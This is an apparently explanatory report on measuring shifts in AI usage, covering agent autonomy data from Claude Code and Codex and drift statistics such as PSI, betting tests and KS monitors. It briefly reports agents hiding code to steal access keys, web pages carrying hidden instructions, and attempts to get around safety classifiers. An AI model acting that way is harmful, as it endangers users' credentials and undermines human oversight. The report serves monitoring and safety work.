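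A likely explanation is that the people who delegated most were moving to other products. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 data, noted that coding was shifting from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. Suppose users of a chat app delegate the whole task in 50 of every 100 conversations, and 20 of those 50 then move to a coding agent. The app is left with 30 delegated conversations out of 80, so the delegated share falls from 50% to about 38%, even though nobody delegates any less.

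### The longest turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published on 18 February 2026, was the first from a major developer to measure how much freedom people gave an agent across a whole product. One measure was the length of a turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable.

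The change was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A dashboard showing only the median and the 95th percentile, a sensible choice for most products, would have shown almost no change.

Anthropic attributes the stable median to rapid user growth. New users tend to supervise Claude closely, and enough were joining to offset the experienced users who were giving it more freedom. The top of the distribution rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so a developer that checked usage only at each model release could have missed the rise for months.

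How much such rare turns matter to a guarantee depends on how failures arise. If the chance of failure is proportional to working time, one 45-minute turn carries as much risk as 60 turns of 45 seconds. If one turn in every 1,000 lasted 45 minutes and the rest lasted the median 45 seconds, the long turns would add about 6% to the total risk. The effect would be larger if mistakes build on each other while nobody is watching.

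The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the distribution changed both because of these new users and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, interpreted the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

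The number of long turns can rise even as the 99.9th percentile of turn length falls. Suppose a product has a million turns a week, of which 1,000 last more than 45 minutes. If its traffic doubles and only 0.07% of turns are that long, the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes, but the number of long turns rises to 1,400. A company that wants to know how much unsupervised work its model does should therefore count the turns above a fixed length as well as tracking a percentile.

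An overall average can also hide the increase in automatic approval with experience, from about 20% of sessions to over 40%. Suppose a product has 1,000 weekly sessions, half from newcomers, who approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions, and half from experienced users, who do so in 40%. The overall rate is 30%, or 300 sessions. If the product grows to 2,000 sessions and newcomers account for three quarters of them, the overall rate falls to 25%, but the number of automatically approved sessions rises to 500.

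People can still supervise an agent when they approve its actions automatically. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. The two methods do not provide the same guarantee, because a user who must approve a deletion can prevent it, while a user who is watching may interrupt only after it has happened.

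Claude classified 73% of tool calls on Anthropic's API as having some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones, so the overall figure overstates supervision of the most demanding work.

The share of tool calls that appeared irreversible was 0.8%. If these calls were spread evenly and independently, about 80% of sessions with 200 calls would contain at least one. The true share of sessions is likely to be lower, because irreversible calls probably cluster in certain products, such as agents that email customers. Anthropic couldn't calculate it because the API calls weren't linked to one another.

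In the study, Anthropic also grouped similar tool calls and scored each group for risk and autonomy. Most groups scored low on risk, and few scored high on both. In one group that did, agents hid code in software to steal access keys. Agents trading cryptocurrency on their own scored high on autonomy but low on risk, while agents retrieving patients' medical records scored relatively high on risk but low on autonomy. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests. Its aggregation thresholds also removed the smallest groups.

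### Users and tokens in the Codex study

Four months later, OpenAI published *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of the move from ChatGPT to Codex. It compared people with personal accounts, people with business or enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own staff. As in OpenAI's earlier study of ChatGPT, software classified the messages and the researchers didn't read them. The table covers everyone who used either product in the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

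| Population | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Among personal accounts, agentic use involved a nearly negligible share of users but accounted for about a sixth of the two products' output. These figures imply that a Codex user with an organisational account generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average active user generated in ChatGPT, and that the ratio for personal accounts was at least 20.

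How analysts average usage across people can make a similar difference. Among engineers with organisational accounts, the average person produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the group's total tokens. The first figure gives each engineer equal weight, however little they use the products. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 50,000 in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, while Codex's share of the total is about 85%. The gap was proportionally wider among legal staff, where the average person produced 1.9% of their tokens in Codex but Codex accounted for 17.6% of the total.

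The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with faster growth among non-developers than developers. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of output rose from near zero in January to about 20% in early April, then to roughly 75% within a month. A company that reviewed its usage quarterly might have seen Codex go from a minor form of use to the main one between consecutive reviews.

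People also handed over larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users sent at least one request that would, by a model's estimate, take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. For tasks of at least an hour, it rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. These results come from a random 0.1% of personal accounts whose owners allow OpenAI to train on their data.

Some of this rise may come from people sending more requests, because the measure counts anyone who sends even one large task. If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of being a day-long task, the measure would count about 2% of people who sent four requests and about 26% of people who sent 59. Requests per person would have had to grow almost fifteenfold to explain the whole increase, so the requests themselves had very probably become larger.

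As with Claude Code, the growth in unsupervised work was concentrated among a few people. The typical outside user still ran Codex only intermittently, but at the 99th percentile, the total time a person's agents worked in a day grew by about 25% for organisational accounts and about 50% for personal ones over the study period. About a third of outside users ran more than one agent at once at some point during the week to 11 June. A person who watches several agents has less time to check each one, and a record of single sessions only would not show this.

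Product names were a poor guide to agentic use. In the same week, Codex called an outside tool in 60.3% of its turns and ChatGPT in 21.9%. If Codex handled 2% of all turns and ChatGPT the other 98%, a company that counted only Codex would miss about 95% of the turns with a tool call. Many of ChatGPT's calls were probably web searches, which Yang and colleagues would not have counted as agentic. The monitoring team should therefore record the product, which tools the model called, and whether those tools could change anything.

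### The same tasks, delegated more

Anthropic's June 2026 report on the economic uses of Claude is the clearest evidence that a list of tasks can miss much of the shift. A classifier rated how much Claude made its own decisions in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat service and Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work. Since Cowork is also an agent, the gap between Claude Code and chat alone is probably wider.

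Anthropic found that about a third of this gap arose because people used the products to make different kinds of output. Building an app leaves more to Claude's judgement than translating a letter, whatever the product. The other two thirds arose because people delegated more when they used Claude Code for the same tasks.

Suppose that in a chat app, 80% of conversations produce explanations, with an autonomy score of 2, and 20% produce scripts, with a score of 3, so the average is 2.2. In an agent, the mix is 70% explanations and 30% scripts, and that alone would raise the average to 2.3. If the agent's users also delegate more, so that each kind of output scores 0.2 points higher, the average becomes 2.5. An analyst with only a task list would see the change in mix, which accounts for 0.1 of the 0.3 rise, but not the increase in delegation, which accounts for the other 0.2.

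In Anthropic's data, blog posts and articles show the most striking difference between Claude Code and chat or Cowork. The requests were similar, but the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. A task list would record both as "writing an article", even though the Claude Code user had perhaps only one chance, at the end, to correct a false claim before publishing, compared with a dozen for the chat or Cowork user.

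Model choice was not the main reason for the difference. Claude Code users chose Opus, Anthropic's more capable model line, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with Sonnet, a smaller model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. A developer that moves its users from a chat app to an agent should therefore expect them to delegate more, even if the model stays the same. However, these figures compare two products over the same period rather than following people as they switch. People who chose Claude Code may already have been more inclined to delegate.

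Anthropic's study shows that the developer needs to test the same task at different levels of autonomy to find out how many more failures a gap of 0.37 points would cause. The study doesn't show this itself, because an autonomy score isn't a failure rate.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures delegation outside the developers' own logs, using descriptions of agents that people have configured on GitHub. People who configure an agent have decided to hand over a kind of task, whereas it is rarely clear from a chat transcript whether the person handed over the work or only wanted help with it. The descriptions show what people intended an agent to do, but not how often they ran it.

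### Developers' staff as early adopters

Johnston and colleagues note that use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like use in outside organisations in June 2026. The company could therefore have studied this kind of agentic use among its own employees six months or more before it became common elsewhere.

Staff use is an imperfect guide to how other users will behave, because OpenAI's employees had no usage limits, knew the models well and received training in Codex. Some customers may never reach the same level of use, or may reach it with different tasks. Testers could still have drawn test cases from staff use before customers adopted the same habits, then reweighted them once customer data arrived.

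*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff had logged six hours for every hour worked by an employee. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the combined hours of interactive and fully autonomous agents first exceeded human hours in March.

Supervision had become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People had responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents. Business Today also reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so they were still stopping often for instructions or approval. But approval is a stronger safeguard when the person giving it has read the work, and a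 count of approvals doesn't show whether they have. A company that relies on human approval in its guarantee could also record how much of the output people read.

### When the evidence became public

Publication delays only partly explain why the shift was easy to miss. Perplexity's study appeared about six weeks after its data ended, and OpenAI's Codex study and Anthropic's autonomy study each included data from the month it came out. Other sources were slower. In mid-November 2026, the public page for Anthropic's economic data still listed 26 June as its last update.

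The choice of what to measure caused longer delays. In autumn 2025, Anthropic already had Claude Code logs in which turns were getting longer, but its published figures for that season described chats and API requests by task and style of use. OpenAI's September 2025 analysis of ChatGPT covered what people asked for and left out Codex. Nobody could have detected the rise of agents from either publication, even if the companies had released them sooner.

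By the end of 2025, published usage data showed that Anthropic's staff were letting Claude make longer runs of tool calls and that Perplexity's users were giving an agent personal errands as well as work. By March 2026, the published data also included OpenRouter's 15% figure, the growing number of long turns in Claude Code and the rise in action tools. This was enough to justify testing agents separately from chat, although other companies couldn't tell from it how large their own agentic share was.

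The invented company drew up its baseline record in the same month. Its traffic contained no agentic use because the assistant had no tools, so monitoring could not have shown how customers would behave once it had them. The Perplexity study, by then three months old, listed deleting emails among the tasks people gave to an agent. Before connecting the assistant to email, the company could have used that list to choose its first test cases and started to record which deletions users approved themselves.

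## Telling a change in use from a change in measurement

After the company adds email and starts comparing each month's usage with its baseline record, it will see the shares of different uses change constantly. Sometimes only the measurement has changed, for instance because a new classifier labels the same conversations differently. In that case, the old test supports the guarantee as well as before. Other changes are real but have ordinary causes, such as a school holiday, a wave of new customers or users moving to another product. These can still affect the guarantee. If a flu season increases health questions, for example, the failure rate rises even if the company knows why.

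Published usage data contain examples of each cause, often with enough numbers to estimate how much of a shift that cause explains. The best source is the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on the economic uses of Claude.

### Calendar effects

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Comparing whole weeks removes most of this effect, but comparing calendar months leaves some of it. April 2026 had eight weekend days and May had ten. If traffic were the same every day, personal use would rise from 39.0% in April to 39.8% in May without anyone changing their habits.

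Earlier Economic Index reports each drew on a single seven-day sample. Every sample includes a weekend, so the weekly cycle hardly affects comparisons between them. Annual events, however, can distort those comparisons badly. Tax questions, for instance, stayed at their peak of eight times the normal level on 14 and 15 April, then dropped sharply after the US filing deadline. If they normally make up 0.5% of conversations, a week with those two days and five ordinary ones would average 1.5%. An analyst who compared that week with one in May would conclude that interest in tax had fallen by two thirds.

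The reports of September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 use data from weeks in August, November and February, so any difference between them could be partly seasonal. Coursework, for example, fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, when students in some countries were on break. Anthropic grouped countries by school calendar and found a drop of 5 percentage points where school was in term and 12 points where most students were on break. If coursework would otherwise have fallen equally in both groups, the break accounts for the extra 7 points in the second group. An overall drop of 7 points implies that this group produced about two sevenths of the conversations, so the break explains only about 2 points of the overall drop and the other 5 need a different explanation.

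### Movement between products

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. Anthropic attributes this to coding work moving to Claude Code, which is part of the API sample.

Suppose a chat service and an API each handle 1,000 requests, with 370 coding requests in chat and 440 on the API. If 100 coding requests move from chat to the API, coding's share falls from 37% to 30% in chat (270 of 900) and rises from 44% to 49% on the API (540 of 1,100). Coding still makes up 810 of the 2,000 requests overall, even though the changes within each service are close to the ones Anthropic measured.

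Real traffic is harder to add up because Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. When a job moves from chat to Claude Code, the chat service loses one conversation and the API may gain dozens of records. To combine data from the two products, the analyst has to count something that means the same in both, such as the number of people who used Claude for coding that week.

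In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. They suggest that programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. But total messages grew more than fivefold over the same year, so the number of technical messages roughly doubled.

Whether a move from the chat app to the coding agent matters depends on which products the guarantee covers. If it covers both, the same people may still be doing the same work, although they tend to supervise a coding agent less closely than a chat. If it covers only the chat app, the mix of use there has changed, even if total use hasn't.

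### The automation and augmentation series

Anthropic's longest-running measure of how people work with Claude shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. A model labels each conversation as automation or augmentation, though a few fit neither category. In automation, the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth (the "directive" type) or gives Claude feedback as it completes the task. In augmentation, the user learns about something, works through a task with Claude or asks for comments on their own work.

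| Claude.ai data from | Directive | All automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The August figures were the first in which automation exceeded augmentation. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the models had improved or that users had grown more confident about delegating, and that the user base might also have changed. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic suggested that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, had encouraged people to work more collaboratively. It concluded that automation was still rising in the long run, but more slowly than the August spike had implied. PPC Land reported that augmentation had edged up to 53% by February 2026.

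Anthropic also changed the model that assigned the labels, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the early spring 2025 data to Sonnet 4 for the August data. Appel and colleagues relabeled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7 and found 45% automation instead of 49%. Directive use still rose significantly with the older model. It also rose across a wide range of occupations, so a change in the mix of tasks did not explain the increase.

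For November, Anthropic switched models again, to Sonnet 4.5. It disclosed the switch and said the effects of such changes are usually modest, but it didn't give a comparable figure from Sonnet 4. Automation fell 4 points from August to November, the same difference that the previous switch had made. Anthropic notes that the return to augmentation occurred across a broad range of occupations. This makes a change in tasks less likely, but a classifier that was slightly more likely to label conversations as collaborative would also have produced a shift in every occupation. Directive use fell more, by 7 points, which suggests that at least part of the change was real.

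The API figures are harder to explain. Anthropic reported that automation stood at 77% in August and about 75% in November, then "decreased sharply" in February. The main text of the March report gives no reason for the drop. PPC Land attributes it to a shift in how workflows are classified. This is plausible because Claude Code had come to supply a large share of the API sample, in which Anthropic labels each request separately. A classifier could mistake a step in a long agent run for a person refining a task with Claude, even if the person was absent.

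If that is what happened, the measured share of automation fell because agents were doing more. According to the same report, the shares of API use for automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled since November. A team that took the drop in automation as a sign of closer supervision could therefore have been badly wrong.

Automation also differs from autonomy. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which counts as automation although it leaves Claude little to decide. Even a perfectly measured rise in automation might come from more translation requests, which would be very little evidence about the risk of unsupervised agents.

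### Other changes of instrument

A developer can also change the categories, the sampling or the set of products it measures. Anthropic did all three in June 2026. It can't compare the results of its new classifier for a conversation's output with earlier values unless it also runs the classifier on older conversations.

The June report also groups chat with Cowork, the agent for office work. In the earlier reports, personal use of Claude.ai was 35% in November and 42% in February. The weekday and weekend figures from June average about 39% over a week, assuming equal traffic every day. The fall from February to June could be due to the inclusion of Cowork, which people probably use for work more often than they do chat.

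The figures for coding on Claude.ai can also mislead. Appel and colleagues put coding's share at about 37% in August, and the March report put it at 35% in February, a relative fall of only about 5%. Yet the March report gives the fall as 18%, which would have taken the share from 37% to about 30%. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the newer figure uses the 2019 edition of the US occupation codes, while earlier reports used the 2010 edition. Most of the gap between 30% and 35% is probably due to the new codes, which hid much of a real shift.

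### Changes in who is using the service

A share can also change because the mix of users has changed. To check this, analysts group users into cohorts by when they signed up, then test whether behavior has changed within each cohort or one cohort now makes up more of the traffic.

In the ChatGPT study, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the change came mainly from within cohorts, rather than from non-professionals joining later. Newer cohorts did send a higher share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within every cohort. Among people who had joined by the middle of 2024, it stayed very close to the share for all users. Work messages also more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

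The invented company can calculate the split exactly. Suppose health questions rose from 10% of turns in March to 16% in September, and the company groups its users by the year they joined.

| Joined in | Share of turns, March | Health questions, March | Share of turns, September | Health questions, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80% | 9% | 50% | 13% |
| 2026 | 20% | 14% | 50% | 19% |

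The within-cohort part is each cohort's change in behaviour, multiplied by its average share of turns:

65% × 4 points + 35% × 5 points = 4.35 points.

The between-cohort part is each cohort's change in share, multiplied by its average rate of health questions:

−30 points × 11% + 30 points × 16.5% = 1.65 points.

Together they account for all 6 points, and almost three quarters of that increase came from people changing what they ask. The failure rate depends on the 16% regardless of its origin, but the split helps with forecasting. If the growth had come only from newcomers, it would slow when sign-ups slowed.

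Usage within a cohort can change even if no individual's usage does, because some people leave. If the 2025 users who stopped using the assistant were mostly those who wanted help with writing, health questions would make up a larger share of the remaining use. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison of new and long-standing users has the same problem, since it can't observe people who have stopped using Claude. Following a fixed group of accounts from March to September would solve the problem, but only for those who stayed.

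Sometimes a rough upper limit is enough to judge how much of a change came from new users. Personal use of Claude.ai rose by 7 points between November and February, and the February sample overlapped with Super Bowl adverts that brought in many first-time users. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. Even if new users had replaced everyone who joined a year earlier, the personal share would have risen by only 6 points. The actual turnover was much smaller, so new users probably explain only a minor part of the rise.

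### Bridging old and new measurements

When a company replaces a classifier, it should run the old one on new conversations and the new one on old conversations. For example, if a company measures how often people hand over a whole task and changes its classifier between March and September, it should run the old classifier on September's conversations and the new one on March's.

| | March conversations | September conversations |
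|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 20% | 24% |
| New classifier | 23% | 31% |

The dashboard would show a jump from 20% to 31%. The rise is 4 points when both months are measured with the old classifier and 8 with the new one, so at least 3 of the 11 points came from the switch. The gap between the classifiers is also wider in September (7 points) than in March (3 points), which suggests that the September traffic contains a kind of delegation that the old classifier misses. Appel and colleagues ran the old classifier on new data, which showed that the rise in directive use had not come from the switch alone. They did not run the new classifier on the earlier conversations, so they could not tell what it would have found there.

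This comparison is possible only if the company has kept the old model, its exact instructions and a set of old conversations. Privacy rules may require it to delete the conversations, so it should also keep a fixed sample of hand-labelled conversations that it has permission to store. Anthropic checks some of its classifiers on conversations that users submitted with feedback, which its staff are allowed to read. Chatterji and colleagues published their classifiers' labels for 100,000 messages from the public WildChat collection. Anyone can run another classifier on the same messages and count the disagreements, although the published labels may also be wrong.

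A frozen sample reveals how often a classifier misses real cases and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that people truly hand over the whole task in 20% of conversations. A classifier that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others will report 22%. One that catches 95% and wrongly flags 10% will report 27%. If the company knows the two error rates, it can work backwards:

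true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

For the second classifier, this is (27 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or 20%. The correction assumes the classifier makes errors at the same rates on current traffic as on the sample. This becomes less likely as the sample ages. For example, a sample from March would contain no email tasks. The company should therefore add a separate set of new conversations every few months and leave the original sample unchanged.

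Accounting for seasonal effects requires comparing usage with the same weeks a year earlier, or at least with whole weeks that contain the same holidays. But waiting a year for a comparison may be too slow, because a coding agent can go from a fifth of a department's output to three quarters within a month. It is faster to compare with a group that the seasonal event didn't affect, as Anthropic did with the countries where school was in term.

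Chatterji and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They ran the same classifiers over the whole period and averaged their charts over 28 days, which evens out differences between weekdays and weekends. Messages from people who weren't logged in were available only from March 2025, so they left those messages out of every month. This narrowed the study but prevented an artificial jump in the middle of the series.

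### Explaining away a real change

A team that knows all these causes can explain away almost any shift. Between spring and August 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%, and internet-based research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. These increases probably reflect a real change in use, although an analyst could easily have dismissed them because both shares were tiny and Anthropic had changed its classifier in the meantime. A new classifier is unlikely to multiply the shares of two related tasks by 16 and 90 while automation as a whole moves by 4 points. Appel and colleagues link the increases to web search and a research mode, which Anthropic had launched in March and April. Claude had begun to read web pages, which can contain false information or hidden instructions, and a test of ordinary chat would not have covered those risks.

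The share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% in the year to July 2025. It spiked sharply in April, after OpenAI released new image-generation features, then fell back but settled well above its old level. Novelty therefore explains only part of the increase.

To avoid this error, the team should write down how large an effect its explanation predicts and when the effect should end. Personal use should drop again on Monday, tax questions should return to normal soon after the deadline, and coursework should recover once term starts. If the shift is larger than predicted or outlasts its supposed cause, the team should treat the remainder as a real change in use. In the coursework example, school holidays explained less than half of the fall.

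## Statistical tests for a changed usage mix

After a team has ruled out changes in measurement and allowed for known causes such as school holidays, it has to judge whether the remaining change in the usage mix is large and whether chance could have produced it. In a big service with millions of conversations, almost any change is too large to be due to chance. Judging whether the change is large is harder, because a new use that grows from almost nothing can undermine a guarantee while barely moving the usual measures.

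### Measuring the size of a shift

Anthropic found that between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude.ai conversations about coursework fell and the share for personal use rose by the same amount. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* also gives the share for work, which appears in a chart in Anthropic's report.

| Use | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change | Contribution to PSI |
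|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 45% | −1 point | 0.0002 |
| Personal | 35% | 42% | +7 points | 0.0128 |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% | −7 points | 0.0322 |

The total variation distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs:

½ × (0.01 + 0.07 + 0.07) = 0.075.

This means about 7.5% of conversations would have to switch category to turn the November mix into the February one. The distance is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The distance also limits how much a change in shares alone can raise the overall failure rate.

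The population stability index (PSI) gives more weight to proportional changes. Banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit model. The formula is

PSI = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

The result for Claude.ai is about 0.045. Coursework and personal use both changed by 7 percentage points, but coursework contributes more than twice as much to the result because its share started smaller.

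By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who did not link them to a particular size of shift or to sampling error. The PSI for Claude.ai is below 0.1, so it would need no action under this convention, even though coursework fell by more than a third.

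The levels work even less well for detecting growth in a small new use. If agentic use doubled from 1% to 2% of sessions, the PSI would be only 0.007. The share would have to pass 6% before the PSI reached 0.1.

Both measures also depend on how the analyst defines the categories. Personal use and coursework together made up 54% of conversations in both months, so an analyst who recorded only "work" and "other" would have found almost no change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that PSI is infinite when a category appears in only one of the two mixes. For the invented assistant, a single request to clear an inbox would add a new category and make PSI infinite. The usual fix is to assign the new category a tiny share of the baseline, but PSI then depends on the share chosen. It is simpler to list new categories separately, with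 their shares.

### Significance in very large samples

A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If each month's sample has a million conversations and personal use makes up 35% of them, the standard error of a change in that share is about 0.07 percentage points. A rise to 35.2% would be three standard errors. Chance produces a change at least that large about 3 times in 1,000, but few guarantees could depend on a 0.2-point change in personal use.

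Anthropic's own results show the same effect. The schooling needed to understand a typical prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, one of several changes that Anthropic calls slight. Yet all but one of the changes in that comparison were significant at the 0.001 level.

These calculations treat conversations as independent, although one person's conversations tend to be alike. If each user contributed ten nearly identical conversations, the sample would be equivalent to about 100,000 independent ones. The standard error would then be 0.2 points, so a change of half a point would still be significant.

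In small samples, by contrast, chance can produce a high PSI. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers spread over ten equally common categories. Even with no real change, the PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, recommend putting error bars on the index because it is an estimate. In their loan data, the PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdown had cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, but the error bars were too wide to establish that the shift was real. A smaller rise began in May and lasted, and its error bars stayed above zero.

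Error bars help when a product is new or a category has few users, but with a million conversations they will nearly always exclude zero. Potgieter and colleagues suggest testing whether any category has moved by more than a tolerated amount, such as 5 points, and adjusting the test's alarm level to the sample size. On Claude.ai the sampling error is so small that the result depends almost entirely on the tolerance. A 7-point move exceeds a tolerance of 5 points but not one of 10, so whoever runs the test still has to justify the tolerance they choose.

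### Learning the alarm level from normal weeks

A company can also set its alarm threshold from how much its usage mix normally varies. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) does this for computer logs, which record events such as failed sign-ins. The method squares each category's change in share, divides by its baseline share and adds up the results. It then compares the total with totals from past periods known to be normal.

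The score can also be broken down by category to show which ones are responsible for the shift. For the Claude.ai figures, it would be 0.040, of which coursework contributes 0.026. In Ahmed's illustration, one source grows from 2% to 30% of failed sign-ins while the total number of failed sign-ins stays the same. That source accounts for 98% of the score, but a monitor that tracked only the total would detect no change.

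Ahmed tested the method on three public collections of system logs. With the method set to allow a 5% false alarm rate, the actual rates were between 3.8% and 4.6%. It detected every anomaly in one collection and 76% in another, but only 21% in the third.

The method performed worst when activity moved between categories that were already common. Ahmed reassigned some events in normal periods to other categories, then measured how often an altered period scored as more unusual than a normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The method reached 79% when the events went to rare categories but 40% when they went to common ones, which means the altered periods in the second case tended to look more normal than the originals. Dividing by the baseline share makes the method sensitive to new uses, but it could miss a large move between common ones, such as from writing help to health questions.

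Accuracy also fell when the baseline was old. On one supercomputer's logs, the same measure of accuracy was 92% when Ahmed drew the baseline from the whole period and 70% when it came only from the first half. Updating the baseline would help detect sudden changes, but a company with a guarantee must also keep the original. Otherwise usage could drift slowly until it was far from what the company tested, without ever looking unusual.

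The approach is slow to set up with weekly data. If usage hasn't changed, a new week has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first against 99 past weeks, so an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 99 normal weeks for comparison. Daily data would shorten the wait, but a company that compared weekdays only with weekdays would still need about four and a half months.

### Repeated looks and testing by betting

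A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team runs it once. If the team ran it on a fresh sample every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. Checking 50 categories each week would produce two or three false alarms a week. The team could make each test stricter to compensate, but it would have to know the number of tests in advance, and simple corrections tend to be too strict when successive tests share data.

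Sequential tests let the team check the data as often as it likes. One way to build them is to bet against the claim that the usage mix has not changed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes the principle. The tester places a bet at each step, on terms that give no expected profit if the claim is true, so a large profit is evidence against the claim.

A developer might want to know if agentic use, which makes up 1% of sessions in a service's baseline record, reaches 2%. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and draws sessions at random. Each agentic session multiplies the stake by 2, which is 2% divided by 1%. Each non-agentic session multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. An alarm sounds if the stake reaches 100.

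While the true share is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then puts the chance that it ever reaches 100 at no more than 1 in 100, however long the test runs.

If the true share is 2%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per session. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the alarm takes roughly 1,200 sessions. By then the developer will have seen about 24 agentic sessions instead of the expected 12. A conventional test with the same false-alarm rate would need about as many sessions for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and the developer could run it only once.

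The time to an alarm depends heavily on the size of the change. At a true share of 5%, the same bet takes about 200 sessions to raise an alarm, but at 1.5% it takes around 12,000. Below about 1.44% the stake tends to shrink, so the test will probably never raise one. A developer that wants to detect a rise to 1.4% needs a different bet.

The 1-in-100 limit also assumes that sessions are independent and that the baseline really is 1%. Seven agentic sessions in a row multiply the stake by 128, so one user could set off the alarm if the developer read sessions in order of arrival instead of sampling them across all users. If the baseline was 1.1% all along, the expected stake grows by 0.1% per session and passes 100 within 5,000 sessions, even though usage hasn't changed.

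A late change takes longer to detect because, after 10,000 sessions at the baseline share, the stake has typically shrunk so far that the test needs about 8,000 extra sessions to recover. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a remedy from earlier work: they start a new stake of 1 at every observation and add all the stakes together. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms, since an alarm level of 100 ensures only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 observations. To guarantee an average wait of at least a million sessions, the developer would have to raise the level to a million, and a rise in the share from 1% to 2% would then take up to about 3,600 sessions to detect.

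### Slow growth and mixed traffic

Many monitors use a sliding window instead, comparing the latest 100 or 200 observations with a fixed reference sample. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested such a monitor on safety classifiers, models that score how harmful a prompt is. The monitor measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in the window and in the reference sample, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, and raised an alarm when the gap was too large.

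The study tested every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each, for a total of 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched abruptly to 300 others, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get around safeguards. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the failures were all due to false alarms. With the smaller window, successful detection took about 40 prompts on average.

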